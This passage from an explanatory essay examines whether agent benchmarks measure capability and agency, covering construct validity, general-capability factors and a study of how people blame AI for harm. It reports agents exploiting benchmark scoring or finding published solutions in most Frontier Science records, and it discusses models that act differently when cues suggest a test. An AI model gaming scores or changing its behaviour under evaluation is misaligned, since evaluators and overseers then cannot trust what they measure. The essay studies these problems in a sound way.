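Tests can also overstate an agent's ability, because they contain shortcuts that ordinary work may lack. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of runs on 15 agent benchmarks for cases in which an agent could score well without the ability being tested, for example by finding a published solution or manipulating the feedback. On one benchmark, Frontier Science, they found evidence of such shortcuts and of agents exploiting the scoring in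 67.0% of the records. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed methods of judging the results.

A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. It might ask for permission more often than it would in ordinary use, or take more risks. Researchers disagree about how to describe this. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), cite an objection by Summerfield and others that some studies of deception assume models can "know" that someone is evaluating them.

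Training could have taught a model to respond differently to typical test wording, whether or not the model knows it is being tested. An evaluator can check for this by giving the model the same tasks with and without likely signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an unrealistically tidy set of files. If the model asks for approval before deleting files in 90% of the runs with these clues and 60% of the runs without them, the clues affect its behaviour. But 60% might not be the rate in ordinary use, because the runs without known clues may contain others that the evaluator hasn't noticed. Records of ordinary use would provide a further check if the tasks and permissions were similar to those in the test.

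### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Even with a fixed boundary and setting, a "planning score" may not measure planning. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure, while reliability is how consistent the results are. Scores can be reliable without being valid if, for example, two language-model judges agree perfectly about how well agents plan only because both give higher scores to long, well-organised answers.

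In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed testing validity by checking that two measures of one property agree with each other more than they agree with measures of different properties. Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that Jacobs and Wallach were among the researchers who later urged machine-learning researchers to hold their benchmarks to standards of construct validity.

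Suppose researchers measure both planning and goal-directedness in two ways, with automatic tests and with a language-model judge. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Scores compared | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (tests) and planning (judge) | The property | 0.5 |
| Planning (judge) and goal-directedness (judge) | The method | 0.8 |
| Planning (tests) and goal-directedness (judge) | Neither | 0.4 |

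The judge's two scores agree more closely than the two planning scores do, so the method explains more than the property. A simple model shows how much more. Assume that four independent sources account for the variation in every score: something common to all the scores (g), the particular property (p), the method (m) and chance. If each source is equally important for every score, the correlations give

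g = 0.4, g + p = 0.5, g + m = 0.8.

So p = 0.1 and m = 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for chance. Only a tenth of the variation in a planning score would be specific to planning. The common part could be general capability, but it could also include a real tendency for systems that plan well to be goal-directed. A high g therefore doesn't prove that either measure is wrong.

Differences between methods matter even when researchers only want to know whether an agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) criticises treating a benchmark's own score, a language-model judge's verdict and automatic checks on the record of a run as interchangeable. An agent can finish a customer's task while breaking company policy, and one of these methods may detect the violation when another does not. A measure can also cover too little. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a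 tool-use benchmark that counts only how often an agent's calls to other software succeed, which would leave out whether the agent chose the right tool.

### Agent benchmarks and general capability

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, because newer models do better on almost everything. Epoch's categories don't include one for agents.

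Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, was high for models that did well on agentic benchmarks such as OSWorld but less well on certain vision and mathematics tests. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This component could reflect a distinct ability to act as an agent, or what Anthropic chose to train its models for.

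Zhu tested the idea of a distinct ability more directly, using 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitated paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with tools. After an adjustment for release dates, these four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then checked whether a single general factor was enough to predict the economic scores:

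1. Hide the scores on one economic benchmark.
2. Summarise the other eleven benchmarks with one factor, and again with three.
3. Use each summary to predict the hidden scores.
4. Compare the errors.

Using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. This suggests that one number for general capability leaves something out. But three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so what is missing doesn't seem to be specific to agents. The result also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

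Knowledge tests that involve no action can predict success as an agent fairly well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 20 models' scores on two question-answering tests with their success on simulated customer-service tasks, and found a rank correlation of 0.60. After adjusting for knowledge, they detected no relationship between task success and any of three agent-safety scores. But with so few models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

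Small samples can produce misleading correlations. The correlation between two of the safety scores was 0.02 among 18 models, but it had been −0.64 among the first seven, which looked like a trade-off.

Wang and colleagues also found a safety score that rewards a system for making no distinctions. A benchmark called R-Judge asks models to say which records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it a score of

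2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A measure of agency could have the same fault if it rewarded agents for asking when an instruction lacked information but barely penalised needless questions. Llama 3.1 70B would do well on such a test because it asked almost every time.

Two different tests of whether models comply with harmful requests had a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for knowledge, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. This is the most encouraging result, because measures of agency need evidence that two tests of one property still agree after researchers account for general ability.

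These studies give little reason to believe that agent benchmarks measure a separate "agentic" ability. They also don't show that Chan and colleagues' four properties are a single property, because the benchmarks mostly score success, which depends on ability, and none of them measures directness.

### How people attribute causality to AI

People's intuitions about who caused a harm can influence legal decisions and public debate. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US to read short stories in which an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed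 in who had chosen the goal and the method.

| Version of the story | Causality, AI | Causality, user | Blame, AI | Blame, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chooses the goal, AI the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute the change between the first two versions to the AI's autonomy. In Chan and colleagues' terms, it is an effect of underspecification, because the AI does the hacking itself in all three versions.

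But the user's intentions also changed. The user orders a crime in the first version and asks only for money in the second. People may have blamed the second user less because that user was innocent, regardless of how much freedom the AI had. The third version supports this explanation. The AI has even more autonomy in that version because it chooses its own goal, but the causality ratings did not differ significantly from those in the second. A better test would keep the user's intentions the same, for example by having every user ask for a crime but letting only some of the AI systems choose how to commit it.

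Another experiment reversed the roles, with the AI giving the instructions and the human doing the hacking. When the hacker was following explicit orders, participants rated a human hacker's causality at about 84 and an AI hacker's at 62. When the hacker had chosen the method, the ratings were about 93 for the human and 80 for the AI. People therefore judged the same act differently depending on who performed it, and measuring only the AI's behaviour wouldn't predict that difference.

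The boundary around the AI also affected the ratings. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78 and 69). They rated the user at 25, down from 51 when the story described a single AI, although the user asked only for money in both stories. Simply describing a system in more detail might therefore make its user seem less responsible.

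### The objection that agency is relational

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency consists of how people treat a system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they say agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, not a property inside an individual. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They conclude that it is nonsensical to say AI systems have "increasing" agency, and they criticise Chan and colleagues for doing so.

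Timaite and Castelle's own account of agency has two parts. *Flexibility* is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* means that others praise or blame the agent, grant it rights and hold it to obligations. They compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found an element of accountability in only one. To show what current systems lack, they ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect it to return the favour.

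They also worry that talk of AI agency benefits AI companies, which can blame a model when something goes wrong if the public believes that the model acts on its own.

Chan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2023. They use "agency" in a deliberately narrow sense that applies only to algorithmic systems, not to humans. They hold that people remain responsible however agentic a system is. They also think society should look beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company cultures that shape what developers do.

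Agency in the narrow sense can still increase, despite the claim that "increasing" agency is nonsensical. If a company stops requiring approval for payments, more payments will go through without a person approving them, whatever anyone thinks of the system. Flexibility in Timaite and Castelle's own account also seems to come in degrees, and it has a lot in common with underspecification and planning. They have shown that such measurements leave out accountability, which Chan and colleagues never claimed to measure.

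Their objection to locating agency inside a model is stronger, at least for directness, which is a property of a deployment.

Timaite and Castelle favour licensing AI agents for limited purposes, and note that California has both granted and revoked such permission for self-driving cars. Measurement would also help with this policy, because a regulator deciding whether to license an agent would want to know what it does without supervision and how often it fails.

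The worry about blame is harder to dismiss, because saying that responsibility stays with people doesn't mean the public will agree. Carro and Lagnado tested part of this worry by adding the AI's developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as a major cause whether it had ignored its safety test results or never run any tests. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. This is some evidence that people don't excuse developers just because an AI acted on its own.

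However, the story told participants exactly what the developer had done wrong, which news reports often can't do. The experiments also didn't test whether the word "agency" shifts blame. Researchers could test this by describing the same incident to two groups, attributing the decision to "an AI agent" for one and to "the company's software" for the other, and comparing how much each group blames the company.
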